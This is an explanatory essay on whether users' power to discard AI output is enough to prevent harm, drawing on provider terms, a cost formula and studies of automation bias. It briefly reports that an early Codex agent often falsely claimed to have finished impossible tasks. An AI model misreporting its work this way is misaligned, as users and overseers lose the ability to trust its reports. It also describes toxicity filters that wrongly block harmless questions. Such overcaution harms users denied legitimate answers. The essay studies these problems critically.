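# When a user's ability to discard AI output is enough to prevent harm

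## What does it mean to say that users can throw bad output away?

Generative AI systems produce text, images and program code, some of which is false, insecure, insulting or damaging to somebody. The company that offers the system, called the provider, can filter the output, attach a warning or change the design before anyone sees the result. Or the user can look at the result and discard it, by ignoring, rejecting or deleting it. When people complain about bad output, providers often reply that users can discard it. Defenders of spam used to argue similarly that recipients had a delete key, and Google has used a version of the argument in a Munich court.

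### The argument at its strongest

An output is only a proposal until a person acts on it. A drafted email does nothing until someone sends it, and a suggested line of code does nothing until a developer puts it into a program. That person usually knows things the provider does not, such as what the text is for, who will read it, and whether a crude joke or a description of a wound belongs there. A filter strict enough to stop every bad output would also stop good ones for every user, while a user who dismisses one bad suggestion loses a second or two. On this view, the provider should make the output easy to refuse and let the user decide.

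The clearest example is the code assistant, a tool that proposes program code to a developer. Copilot, sold by Microsoft's code-hosting company GitHub, shows its suggestions in the editor, visibly distinct from the developer's own code. The developer can accept all or part of a suggestion, dismiss it, or keep typing. GitHub's *Application card* for the feature states, "No code changes occur without deliberate user action." The Copilot product terms, as captured on September 11, 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, likewise state, "It is entirely your decision whether to use Suggestions generated by GitHub Copilot". According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, those product terms now cover only business customers who bought their licences before March 5, 2026.

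OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made its terms on checking output stricter over time. In its March terms, OpenAI (2023) said that users "should evaluate the accuracy of any Output". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, say that users "must evaluate Output" before using or sharing it, and that any use is at their "sole risk". The change from "should" to "must" turns advice into a duty and settles who is to blame when a bad output gets through, but it doesn't show how many users actually check.

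The argument also appears in safety documents, where more depends on it. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (May 16, 2025) describes the risks of Codex, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks by itself. One mitigation it lists for coding mistakes is the user's review of a log and a comparison of old and new code: "This enables users to review, validate, and approve changes before they are committed." OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex*, calls the user's ability to verify the work a safeguard.

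Neither company relies only on users to discard bad output. GitHub also filters suggestions for offensive content and insecure code, and OpenAI ran Codex in an isolated container with no internet access. So the serious version of the claim is that users can be trusted to catch the problems that remain after these measures.

### One output, from generation to use

Suppose a developer asks for a function that looks up customers in a database, and the assistant writes one with a security hole.

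Generating most text and code harms nobody, though generating a few kinds of image is wrong in itself. Agents complicate this because they may run commands as they work, before the user can review the result. OpenAI warned that outside its container, Codex might destroy data in a remote database if it had network access, or delete local files if it ran on a user's own computer. Codex's work is a proposal the user can reject only because engineers built a container that limits what it can affect.

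The provider may keep the prompt and the output even if the user discards the output. OpenAI's terms allow it to use both to improve its services, though users can opt out of training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) made prompts and suggestions available for training from April 24 unless the user opts out. A provider can also record the user's decision to discard a suggestion. Under the terms of Copilot's 2021 preview, GitHub collected data on which suggestions developers accepted, modified or dismissed.

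A user sees the output before deciding whether to throw it away. Looking at a faulty database query doesn't hurt anyone, but a cruel message or a shocking picture can hurt someone as soon as they see it.

The developer now decides whether to keep the output or discard it. This takes time for good outputs as well as bad ones, since nobody knows which is which before looking.

If the developer accepts the function, it goes into a product and someone steals the customers' data. Those customers are third parties, people affected by an output they didn't ask for. In other cases, the third party is the person a text describes or the person who receives it.

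Discarding happens at the decision. It can prevent everything that would have come afterwards and nothing that came before.

### What has to be true for discarding to work

Six conditions follow from that path. The user has to notice the fault and want to reject the output. Rejecting it has to be easy, and possible before the harm occurs. No copy that matters can remain, and the user should be the only person at risk.

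Providers themselves worry that users will not notice bad output. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) examined an earlier OpenAI model, also named Codex, and warned that developers who trust it too much would miss details they would have seen when working by hand. The paper called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Researchers more generally call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. GitHub acknowledges in its own card that mistakes in AI output may be hard to detect. Agents can also give a false account of their work. In early tests of the 2025 Codex, OpenAI found that the agent often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. After extra training, the share of artificial test cases in which it correctly admitted failure rose from 15% to 85%. In the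 remaining cases, the user had to discover the failure from the logs.

The ability to discard bad output prevents harm only if the user wants to discard it. People forget this condition because they assume the user means well. Someone who asked for a forged photograph, for example, will not delete it for being forged.

A careful user protects third parties too, so the condition about other people needs more explanation. The user has to do the checking, but someone else suffers if it fails, so the user has less reason to check than the stakes would justify. The third party also hasn't agreed to anything, because "sole risk" is a term between OpenAI and its user, and the customer whose data leaked isn't part of that agreement.

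### The arithmetic

A simple formula puts these conditions together:

total harm = N × [c + p × (G + (1 − d) × H)]

N is the number of outputs, and p is the share of them that are harmful. Judging one output, good or bad, takes time and effort c. G is the harm from making, storing or showing a harmful output, which occurs before the user decides whether to discard it. H is the harm from use, which occurs only if someone accepts the output, acts on it or passes it on. The rejection rate d is the share of harmful outputs that the user actually discards.

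In an invented example, 2% of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a user who checks them rejects 90% of the harmful ones. Each harmful output the user accepts does H = 100 of harm, and checking each output adds a burden of c = 0.01 in the same units. If the user checks everything, the checking adds 10 and the two harmful outputs that get through do 200 of harm, for a total of 210. If nobody checks, all 20 harmful outputs get through and the total is 2,000. If each harmful output also does 50 of harm before the user decides whether to reject it, both totals rise by 1,000, to 1,210 and 3,000.

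| Invented example | G = 0 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| User discards 90% of harmful outputs | 210 | 1,210 |
| User discards all harmful outputs | 10 | 1,010 |

In the first column, the user's filter is excellent. In the second, the total is still 1,010 even if the user catches every harmful output, and nearly all of that is harm that no decision could have undone. Raising the rejection rate from 90% to 100% reduces the second column's total by 200. Halving the share of harmful outputs, which the provider mostly controls, reduces it by 600.

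Under the formula, checking is worth the trouble when c is smaller than p × d × H. In the example, c is 0.01 and p × d × H is 1.8, so checking is clearly worthwhile. But if the system improves until only one output in 10,000 is harmful, p × d × H falls to 0.009. That is slightly less than c, so a sensible user stops checking, and every remaining harmful output gets through.

The calculation changes when some of the harm falls on third parties. Suppose a proper review takes effort worth 0.5 per output instead of 0.01, which feels closer to the effort of reading someone else's code. With G = 0, the total is then 700, still far below the 2,000 without review, so the user and third parties combined gain from the review. But the user gains only if at least 28% of the harm from use would fall on them. Below that share, a rational, self-interested user would skip the review.

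The formula applies a single rejection rate to all harmful outputs. If users catch the obvious faults but miss the subtle ones, and the subtle ones do more damage, the remaining harm is larger than (1 − d) × H. The formula also omits the opposite error, in which users discard good outputs by mistake and lose their benefit.

### When is the user's filter adequate?

For users' ability to discard bad output to be adequate, little harm must remain after they have discarded what they will, and no one else must be able to prevent the remaining harm more easily.

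Engineers commonly require a system's remaining risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, weighing the safety gained against the cost of gaining it. Khlaaf and colleagues applied this standard to code models. Their paper also shows that considerable risk can remain after controls are applied. In one sample entry, Copilot suggests vulnerable code that endangers the users of the finished software. They first rated this risk "unacceptable". Automated code analysis, targeted training and better documentation lowered the rating only to "undesirable", a grade at which senior management has to decide whether to accept the risk.

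The second test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to weigh the danger against the cost of precautions and then act. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* summarizes the aim as minimizing the total cost of injuries, avoiding them, spreading risk and running the legal system. On this account, society should accept an injury that costs more to prevent than to suffer.

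Suppose the provider in the invented example can add a filter that halves the share of harmful outputs at a cost of 300, including the value of the good outputs it blocks by mistake. With G = 0, the filter saves only 100, less than it costs, so the user is the cheaper avoider. With G = 50, the same filter saves 600, twice its cost, so leaving the matter to the user fails the test.

For AI in general, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find the developer to be the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The operator can do less to reduce harm as the system acts more independently and as the developer knows more about it than the operator does. That conclusion concerns catastrophes and carries less weight for a clumsy sentence in an email, where the writer knows best. *Unsettled Law* (2024) somewhat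 supports the provider's side. It applies the Learned Hand formula, an American negligence rule under which a party is liable if precautions would have cost less than the likelihood of harm times its size. The formula is hard to apply to a general-purpose system, which has so many uses that nobody can say exactly which precautions were reasonable.

The loss can also be shared. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) studied accidents that happen even though both sides took proper care. Legal systems have traditionally put such losses wholly on the injurer or wholly on the victim, but they find conditions under which splitting them works better, for instance when both sides are about equally good at avoiding the risk. They also distinguish care, such as driving slowly, from the level of activity, such as how much someone drives, which corresponds to N in the formula.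 An individual user can check suggestions more carefully, but a provider that shows them at every pause in typing strongly influences how many there are to check.

### Who asked for it, and who sees it

AI images of recognizable people are a good test of whether discarding output prevents harm, because the person pictured is nearly always a third party. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, sorted the harms of these images into seven groups and asked who should prevent them. One of their criteria is whether the prompt itself was harmful. If it was, the user intended the harmful image and shares responsibility for it, and filtering prompts may work well. If a harmless prompt produces a harmful image, the people who select the data and build the model should prevent it. In their hypothetical example, a user types only "person" and gets a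 defamatory picture of someone well known.

Bariach and colleagues treat output that nobody distributes as a separate matter. Most of the harms in their taxonomy arise only when an image circulates, since the person who made it knows that it is artificial. A misleading picture of a politician that stays on one user's computer may hurt no one. They also allow that a user's exposure to harmful output may count for less if the user asked for it, keeps it private and injures no third person. But they make exceptions for child sexual abuse imagery, some sexual images of real people, and demeaning or stereotyped depictions, which can do harm as soon as they exist or as soon as the user sees them. They conclude that only those upstream of the user can prevent that kind of harm. In the formula, it is part of G, which the rejection rate does not affect.

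Discarding works best after a harmless prompt, because that user wants to be rid of the bad output, but that user also did the least to cause it. This mismatch can be severe in copyright cases. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that a model built on tainted data can lead a user who behaves properly to infringe, and that holding users strictly liable for all such infringement would be "neither just nor effective". To discard a copied passage, the user would have to recognize a work they may never have seen, whereas the provider can search the training data for it.

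## When does throwing it away work well?

Most bad output raises none of these difficulties. A chatbot writes a dull birthday message, an image generator draws a dog with five legs, or a phone keyboard suggests the wrong next word. The user sees the fault at a glance, since the output only has to suit the user's taste or purpose. Discarding it takes a second or two, and nobody else sees it. In the formula, c and G are close to zero and d is close to one. H is also small, because a dull message would at most bore its reader.

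Throwing output away also works well when faulty code fails at once, because a developer doesn't have to be suspicious or especially skilled to catch the fault. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, an article on how the company trains its completion model, gives the example of a suggestion containing "dataet" where the developer's variable was "dataset". The editor underlines the unknown name in red, and a developer who overlooks the underline will find out when the program reaches that line and stops.

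### Why developers reject most suggestions

Developers throw away most of what code assistants show them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of JetBrains's code editors accepted 31% of the completions they were shown. Only 31% of the completions generated were shown at all, so users accepted about one in ten of those generated. *Mellum* (2025), a report on the model behind the feature, gives acceptance rates of 30% to 38% across eight programming languages.

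These acceptance rates are workable for code completion, though they would be poor for a colleague's work, because a completion is an unrequested guess that a developer can reject by continuing to type. If a glance takes time c and an accepted completion saves time V, the feature saves time overall when the acceptance rate times V is greater than c. At a 31% acceptance rate, an accepted completion has to save a little over three times as long as a glance takes. If a glance takes one second and an accepted completion saves ten seconds of typing, the developer saves an average of about two seconds per suggestion, even while rejecting roughly two in three.

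A provider could easily raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only closing brackets and other obvious code. GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that developers accept and later keep.

The acceptance rate can be a misleading guide to how much code completion produces, as JetBrains's figures for the language Go show. With a small model running on the developer's own computer, users accepted 42% of suggestions, and completion produced 37% of their code. With a much larger model running in the cloud, they accepted 38%, but completion produced 46%. Both shares of code include the editor's built-in completion, and the comparison was not randomized. Meta's CodeCompose had an acceptance rate of 22% and generated 8% of the company's code, according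 to figures cited in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

So a low acceptance rate can be a good sign, because it can mean that the tool makes ambitious guesses and people feel free to refuse them. But it doesn't measure the rejection rate d, because developers also reject harmless completions that come too early or that they don't need. If 10 of 100 completions are faulty and a developer accepts 31, those 31 could include anywhere from none to all ten of the faulty ones.

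The glances also add up. Developers told GitHub that its "next edit" feature, which proposes changes to existing code, was showing them too many suggestions. In May 2025, GitHub released a version that showed 18.8% fewer, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. Together, those changes left the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged, so nearly a fifth of the interruptions had apparently been useless. The November version showed another 24.5% fewer and raised the acceptance rate by 26.5%, which works out to about 4% fewer accepted suggestions.

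### Is it worth looking at several suggestions?

Users can also ask for several outputs and throw away all but the best. Copilot can offer up to ten solutions to one problem. Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig tested how many of them a developer should read, using 17,048 solutions to 2,025 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. *What Is Generative AI Good For?*, by Stray, Hanssen and colleagues, summarizes the results. Checking four or five solutions was generally enough, and checking all ten might take too long. Solutions further down the list were no less likely to be correct, and the first one was more likely to be wrong. Copilot was unlikely to solve novel or difficult problems at all.

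Oertel and colleagues tested Python, and that last result may not hold for other languages. In *GitHub Copilot*, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024) submitted more than 50,000 Copilot solutions in four languages to LeetCode's automatic tests. In Java and C++, the first suggestion was usually at least as good as the later ones. In Python, later suggestions had higher success rates on medium and hard problems. But Copilot did not produce a fifth or sixth suggestion for every problem, so the rates for those suggestions come from a different and possibly easier set of problems.

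Both studies support looking past the first suggestion. Siroš and colleagues found these success rates:

| Problems | First suggestion correct | At least one suggestion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Java, easy | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| Java, hard | 36.7% | 56.4% |
| Python, easy | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Python, hard | 27.9% | 48.8% |

Extra suggestions help, but less than they would if each one failed independently. Copilot gave an average of six suggestions for each hard Python problem. If each had an independent 27.9% chance of being right, at least one would be right for 86% of the problems, but the actual figure was 48.8%. The suggestions tend to fail on the same problems, so a developer who has rejected five gains little by reading the sixth. Newer models solve far more of these exercises, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for stopping early still applies wherever failures cluster.

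LeetCode also makes discarding unusually easy, because its tests show which solutions to throw away. Developers at work often have to read the candidate solutions themselves, and they may not read them all with equal care. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using Copilot, found that they anchored on the first suggestion they saw. One participant inspected the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest.

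### What does it cost to have the provider choose?

A provider's filter may hide good output along with the bad. De Moor and colleagues tested this kind of filter in JetBrains's editors, using a second model to hide completions the developer would probably reject. They compared users with and without the filter in Java, Python and Kotlin, with 157 to 278 users per language. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% but lowered the share of code written by completion by 10% to 14%. That share fell in all three languages, though the drop wasn't statistically significant in any one of them. If the drop is real, the filter made completion less useful even though the acceptance rate rose.

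Some wrongly hidden suggestions are unavoidable. De Moor and colleagues examined the filter's mistakes and found that accepting or rejecting a completion was often a matter of personal preference. GitHub's developers also disagreed about how often the edit feature should make suggestions, with some wanting fewer and others wanting them constantly. A filter with one setting for everybody can't suit both groups.

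A developer who misses a useful line of code can write it by hand. Filters for offensive text make similar mistakes, and these can harm users more. A common method is toxicity scoring, in which a classifier gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API, an influential scoring system, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. The provider picks a threshold, and the system replaces any output that scores above it with a stock reply such as "I can't talk about that".

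The score estimates how likely the text is to be offensive, not how offensive it is. A mild insult that the classifier recognizes with confidence can therefore score higher than a vicious but unusual one. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee et al., 2024) cites earlier research showing that classifiers wrongly flag African American English, the mock rudeness that some queer communities use among friends, and words that name an identity. The word "queer", for example, appears both in abuse and in what queer people write about themselves, and a classifier that scores the words without information about who is speaking to whom can easily confuse the two. A fixed threshold then blocks the wrongly flagged text, so someone who asks a chatbot what queer theory is may get no answer.

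Some invented numbers show when such a filter is worth having. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 20 harmful ones, a filter catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones. It stops 18 harmful outputs and 29 harmless ones. Let B be the value of a lost good output and H the harm from using a bad one. If nobody checks the output, the filter is worthwhile when H is more than about 1.6 times B. But if users already discard 90% of harmful outputs themselves, only about two of those 18 would have caused harm, and H has to be more than 16 times B. With the same discarding rate, H has to be more than 54 times B for people whose dialect leads the filter to wrongly block 10% of harmless outputs.

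A clumsy or mildly rude sentence falls far short of that, but a leak of customer data could easily exceed it. The calculation assumes that no harm occurs before the user decides, and that the filter is no better at catching faults users miss than faults they notice. A filter aimed at the faults users miss would be worth more.

### Letting users adjust the filter

Chien and colleagues tried a compromise in which the provider keeps an absolute limit and users decide about milder material. In their pilot study, 30 volunteers from Google DeepMind each had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with a language model called Chinchilla. In one conversation, the system blocked everything that scored 0.35 or more. In the other, it blocked everything that scored 0.7 or more, and for scores in between it named the offending phrases and asked whether the participant wanted to see the reply.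 Anyone who looked could then choose whether the system should filter such phrases in future. Participants could therefore make exceptions to the lower threshold one phrase at a time, but they didn't set the thresholds themselves.

The researchers analysed data from 27 participants after excluding three who failed an attention check. Participants who got the choice looked at the flagged reply every time. They chose to adjust the filter for later messages in 68.3% of cases, declined in 14.5% and put off the decision in the rest. The filter stepped in 2.4 times per conversation on average, compared with 4.8 times under the fixed threshold. Average usability scores were 66.8 out of 100 with the choice and 58.9 without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.6 to 13.8 points).

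Oddly, participants felt less able to modify the chatbot's replies when they had the choice. Chien and colleagues suggest that having the choice may have led people to expect more control than they got. The written comments may be more informative than the scores. One participant got so many "I don't know" replies to questions about race and LGBT rights that they mostly talked about class instead. A count of blocked messages would not show that the filter had led this person to change the subject.

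A study this small can show that the mechanism works, that people will use it and that a larger trial is worth running. But the volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI at one technology company, and the researchers collected no demographic data, so the study can't show that the people whom toxicity filters treat worst would benefit. People who study offensive output for a living may also be unusually willing to look at it. And 27 people are too few to rule out uncommon harms. Even if none of them had found a revealed message distressing, as many as one in ten similar people still could.

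Chien and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a system's mistakes during a conversation is a psychological burden, and it would fall most often on the people whose language the classifier misjudges. Giving them the choice still seems better than blocking them with no appeal, at least for text that only the user will read.

### When a fault does not show

Being able to discard output protects users least when bad output looks like good output. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks for code that issues refunds. The assistant writes tidy code that calls a function missing from the payment company's software. The program would crash at once if the call were in the first line, but it is in the part that handles refunds to expired cards, which the developer's tests never reach. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies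 and found invented functions among the reported faults, along with a warning that basic tests may not detect them.

The first of the six conditions to fail is that the user notices the problem. The developer would gladly reject the code, could do so with one keystroke, and still has time before anyone loses money, but nothing prompts them to reject it. The condition that only the user is at risk fails next, when a customer with an expired card asks for a refund and doesn't get it. Until then, the provider's telemetry records the suggestion as accepted and kept, exactly as it would for good code.

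## Do people reject the answers they should reject?

The developer with the faulty refund code saw nothing wrong with it, but people also accept mistakes that they could see if they looked. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The pictures were grids of dark and light squares, and the students only had to judge which colour was more common. Half of them also saw a label, supposedly from an AI, that was right for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten. Students who saw the label misjudged an average of 2.21 of those ten pictures, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't.

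Accepting an AI answer that one should reject is a simple case of automation bias. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which they do something wrong because the machine recommended it. Someone who pastes a chatbot's false claim into a report makes an error of commission.

The students still overruled the wrong label 78% of the time, but judging a paragraph of text takes much longer than comparing two colours.

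### Why fluent text gets less checking

People tend to check a text when something in it jars, such as a clumsy sentence or a contradiction. In human writing, those flaws are somewhat correlated with carelessness about facts. A language model can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so the reader loses that cue. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so don't feel the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. Their experiments didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so they don't establish this explanation, though it is plausible.

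Citations can reassure readers without good reason. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no clear link between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right, though six models are too few to rule out a weak one. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its answers and was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time. A reader who chose between those two by how often they cited sources would have picked the less accurate model.

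The layout of the reply also affects whether people reject what they should. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that writing assistants typically return a long list of revisions and then offer to apply them all. Accepting the whole list takes one click, while accepting only part of it means judging and acting on each revision.

### Suspecting, verifying and bothering

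To reject a bad answer on good grounds, a user has to suspect it, be able to verify it and bother to do so. Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer the name of a helpful court case. The lawyer can look it up in a legal database within a minute, but will do so only if they suspect the case might not exist and think checking is worth the effort, which they may not late at night. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together may doubt the answer and have time to check it, but have no way to judge whether it is right.

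If people check only what they suspect, the rejection rate d is roughly the share of bad answers they suspect, times the share of those they check, times the share of those checks that find the fault. If each share is 60%, they reject only 22% of the bad answers. Raising any one share to 90% brings d up to just 32%, so a remedy aimed at only one of these skills tends to help less than expected.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, gives some reason to treat deciding to check an answer and judging what the check finds as separate skills. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check the answers. People who knew more about chatbots checked no more often than others, but they got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong. Their knowledge seems to have helped them judge what they found.

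Whether users can verify an answer also depends on what the provider shows them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, on medical questions. Of these, 327 cited no source. Overviews lacked sources more often when the question was longer, more complex or riskier, which is when a patient would most need them.

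### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten.

Participants with access to the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could open it beside any puzzle, ask it anything and then write any answer. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation with every answer and presented the wrong ones confidently.

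In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, counting the puzzles for which they never opened it.

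The chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. The chatbot group solved only about 51% of the puzzles, and their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy.

Another experiment gave half of the participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but followed wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with no limit (74.6%). Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason people follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

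Payment and feedback made a bigger difference. In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

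Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. This matters outside the laboratory, where people often have a stake in being right but seldom learn within seconds that they were wrong. If feedback caused most of the improvement, having more to lose won't by itself make users much more careful.

### How much of the error did the chatbot cause?

Counting every followed answer in the 79.8% figure as harm done by the chatbot would exaggerate its effect about threefold. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, people opened it for about 53 and followed its answer on about 42, but they made only about 14 more mistakes than people working alone. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people were already tempted to give, so many of those who followed it would have gone wrong anyway.

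For the same reason, the experiments can't show how much thought went into each decision. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". When they pooled the experiments, they counted every time someone followed a wrong answer as a case of it. That would have included someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at ten cents and then found that the chatbot agreed.

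The rigged assistant was also far less reliable than a real one. Someone who has just caught a chatbot in two mistakes has more reason to doubt it than someone whose chatbot has been right for a month, so people may reject a smaller share of its errors in daily life. They may reject a larger share at work, where they often know the subject and can look things up, because the researchers told online participants to use no outside help. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

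### When is it sensible to defer?

Shaw and Nave say that deferring to an AI is not inherently irrational, and may be the best choice when the system is statistically better than the person. Their results support this. People solved 51% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and 46% alone. If they had kept using it the same way, it would have had to be wrong more than about 64% of the time to leave them worse off than working alone. With a chatbot that is right on 95% of such puzzles, a person who solves fewer than half of them alone should usually take its answer.

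This is a good reason to think users are not being foolish when they accept most of what a good system tells them. It is a much weaker defence of providers who rely on users to catch mistakes because, as the formula showed, sensible users stop checking a system that is rarely wrong.

The defence also works best when a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. That holds for a quiz, but one wrong answer about a drug dose can outweigh a hundred correct ones. Shaw advises users who want to protect their own judgement to form an answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. This gives them something to compare the output with, but they lose much of the time the AI would have saved.

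### Does it help to ask for a reason?

Designers can add friction, a deliberate extra step that slows a decision, such as delaying the AI's suggestion or making the user ask for it. Earlier research that Tao and colleagues cite found that such steps make people more critical. But Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot themselves and still followed most of its wrong answers after opening it.

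Tao and colleagues tested a more demanding step with 129 students in a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short proposal for a study, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The researchers had deliberately built a flaw into each of the others:

- an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
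- an illogical reading of the possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal

Roughly half of the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The others also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who only clicked accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41%. Giving reasons didn't lead students to reject more of the sound suggestions. They accepted 86% of these, compared with 81% for students who only clicked, a difference that was not statistically significant.

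Extra clicks alone seem to have made little difference. When another group of students could accept the whole list at once, 32% did so. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight. Every student saw a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether the note helped, but many students accepted everything despite it.

Students often gave weak reasons for accepting or rejecting the invented theory. One accepted it because "extra evidence always nice". Others rejected it without noticing that it was false. Of those who rejected it, 24 said that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned a factual problem. A student who rejected the theory because it contradicted their argument might well have accepted an invented theory that supported it, so the rejection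 rate overstates how well the students spotted fabrication.

Having to write a reason can make people check, and perhaps make them more suspicious, but it can't give them knowledge they don't have. Tao and colleagues worry that the requirement mostly helps students who already know the subject, and could widen the gap between them and the rest. The researchers couldn't test this because the students worked anonymously. They also couldn't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of spending more time.

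Giving reasons takes time. Excluding those who accepted everything, students typically spent about two minutes on the eight suggestions if they only clicked and about five minutes if they gave reasons, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. If half of all suggestions are flawed, as in the experiment, the extra time is worthwhile when an accepted flaw would take more than about three minutes to fix. If only one in 50 is flawed and the benefit of giving reasons stays the same, the fix would have to take more than about 76 minutes. Asking for reasons therefore makes sense for a grant application or a medical note, but is a nuisance for most emails.

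### What these rejection rates do to the formula

The invented example of 1,000 outputs assumed that users reject 90% of the harmful ones. The experiments produced lower rates, and the table gives the total harm at each rate if no harm occurs before the user decides:

| Task | Harmful outputs rejected (d) | Total harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no payment or feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 1,610 |
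| Puzzles, payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 42% | 1,160 |
| Writing suggestions, clicks only (Tao and colleagues) | 35% | 1,310 |
| Writing suggestions, written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | 59% | 830 |
| Coloured grids (Vicente and Matute) | 78% | 450 |
| Rate assumed earlier | 90% | 210 |

The totals keep the effort of checking at its original low value, which makes the written reasons look slightly better than they should. They also count each accepted error as new harm. That is reasonable for the students' proposals, which didn't contain the flaw until the student accepted it, but it overstates the harm in the puzzles.

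No row predicts how users will behave elsewhere. Tao and colleagues warn that only the difference between their groups is meaningful, because they made flaws so common. Payment and feedback cut the total by 28%, and written reasons cut it by 37%. A provider could get the same 37% reduction by making harmful outputs 37% rarer, without requiring users to write anything.

### How often do people open the sources?

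Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see whether a user rejected an answer, but they can see whether the user opened its sources. In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing for Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

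People may ask different questions when a summary appears, which could explain the gap. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for query length and form and for differences between users. The gap remained, although they stress that browsing records can't prove the summaries caused it. They counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary, so the true figure may be somewhat above 1%.

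People didn't necessarily accept the other 99% without question. Some already knew the answer or didn't care much about it, and others may have checked it against an ordinary result or with another search. But opening the source is the most direct way to find out whether it supports the summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) broke summaries down into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Unsupported claims may still be true, but readers who never open the page can't tell which claims are unsupported, let alone which are false.

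Chatbot users check somewhat more, at least when researchers are watching. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest reference hover rate (about 22%) and click rate (about 12%) of any chatbot tested. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems with less accurate references.

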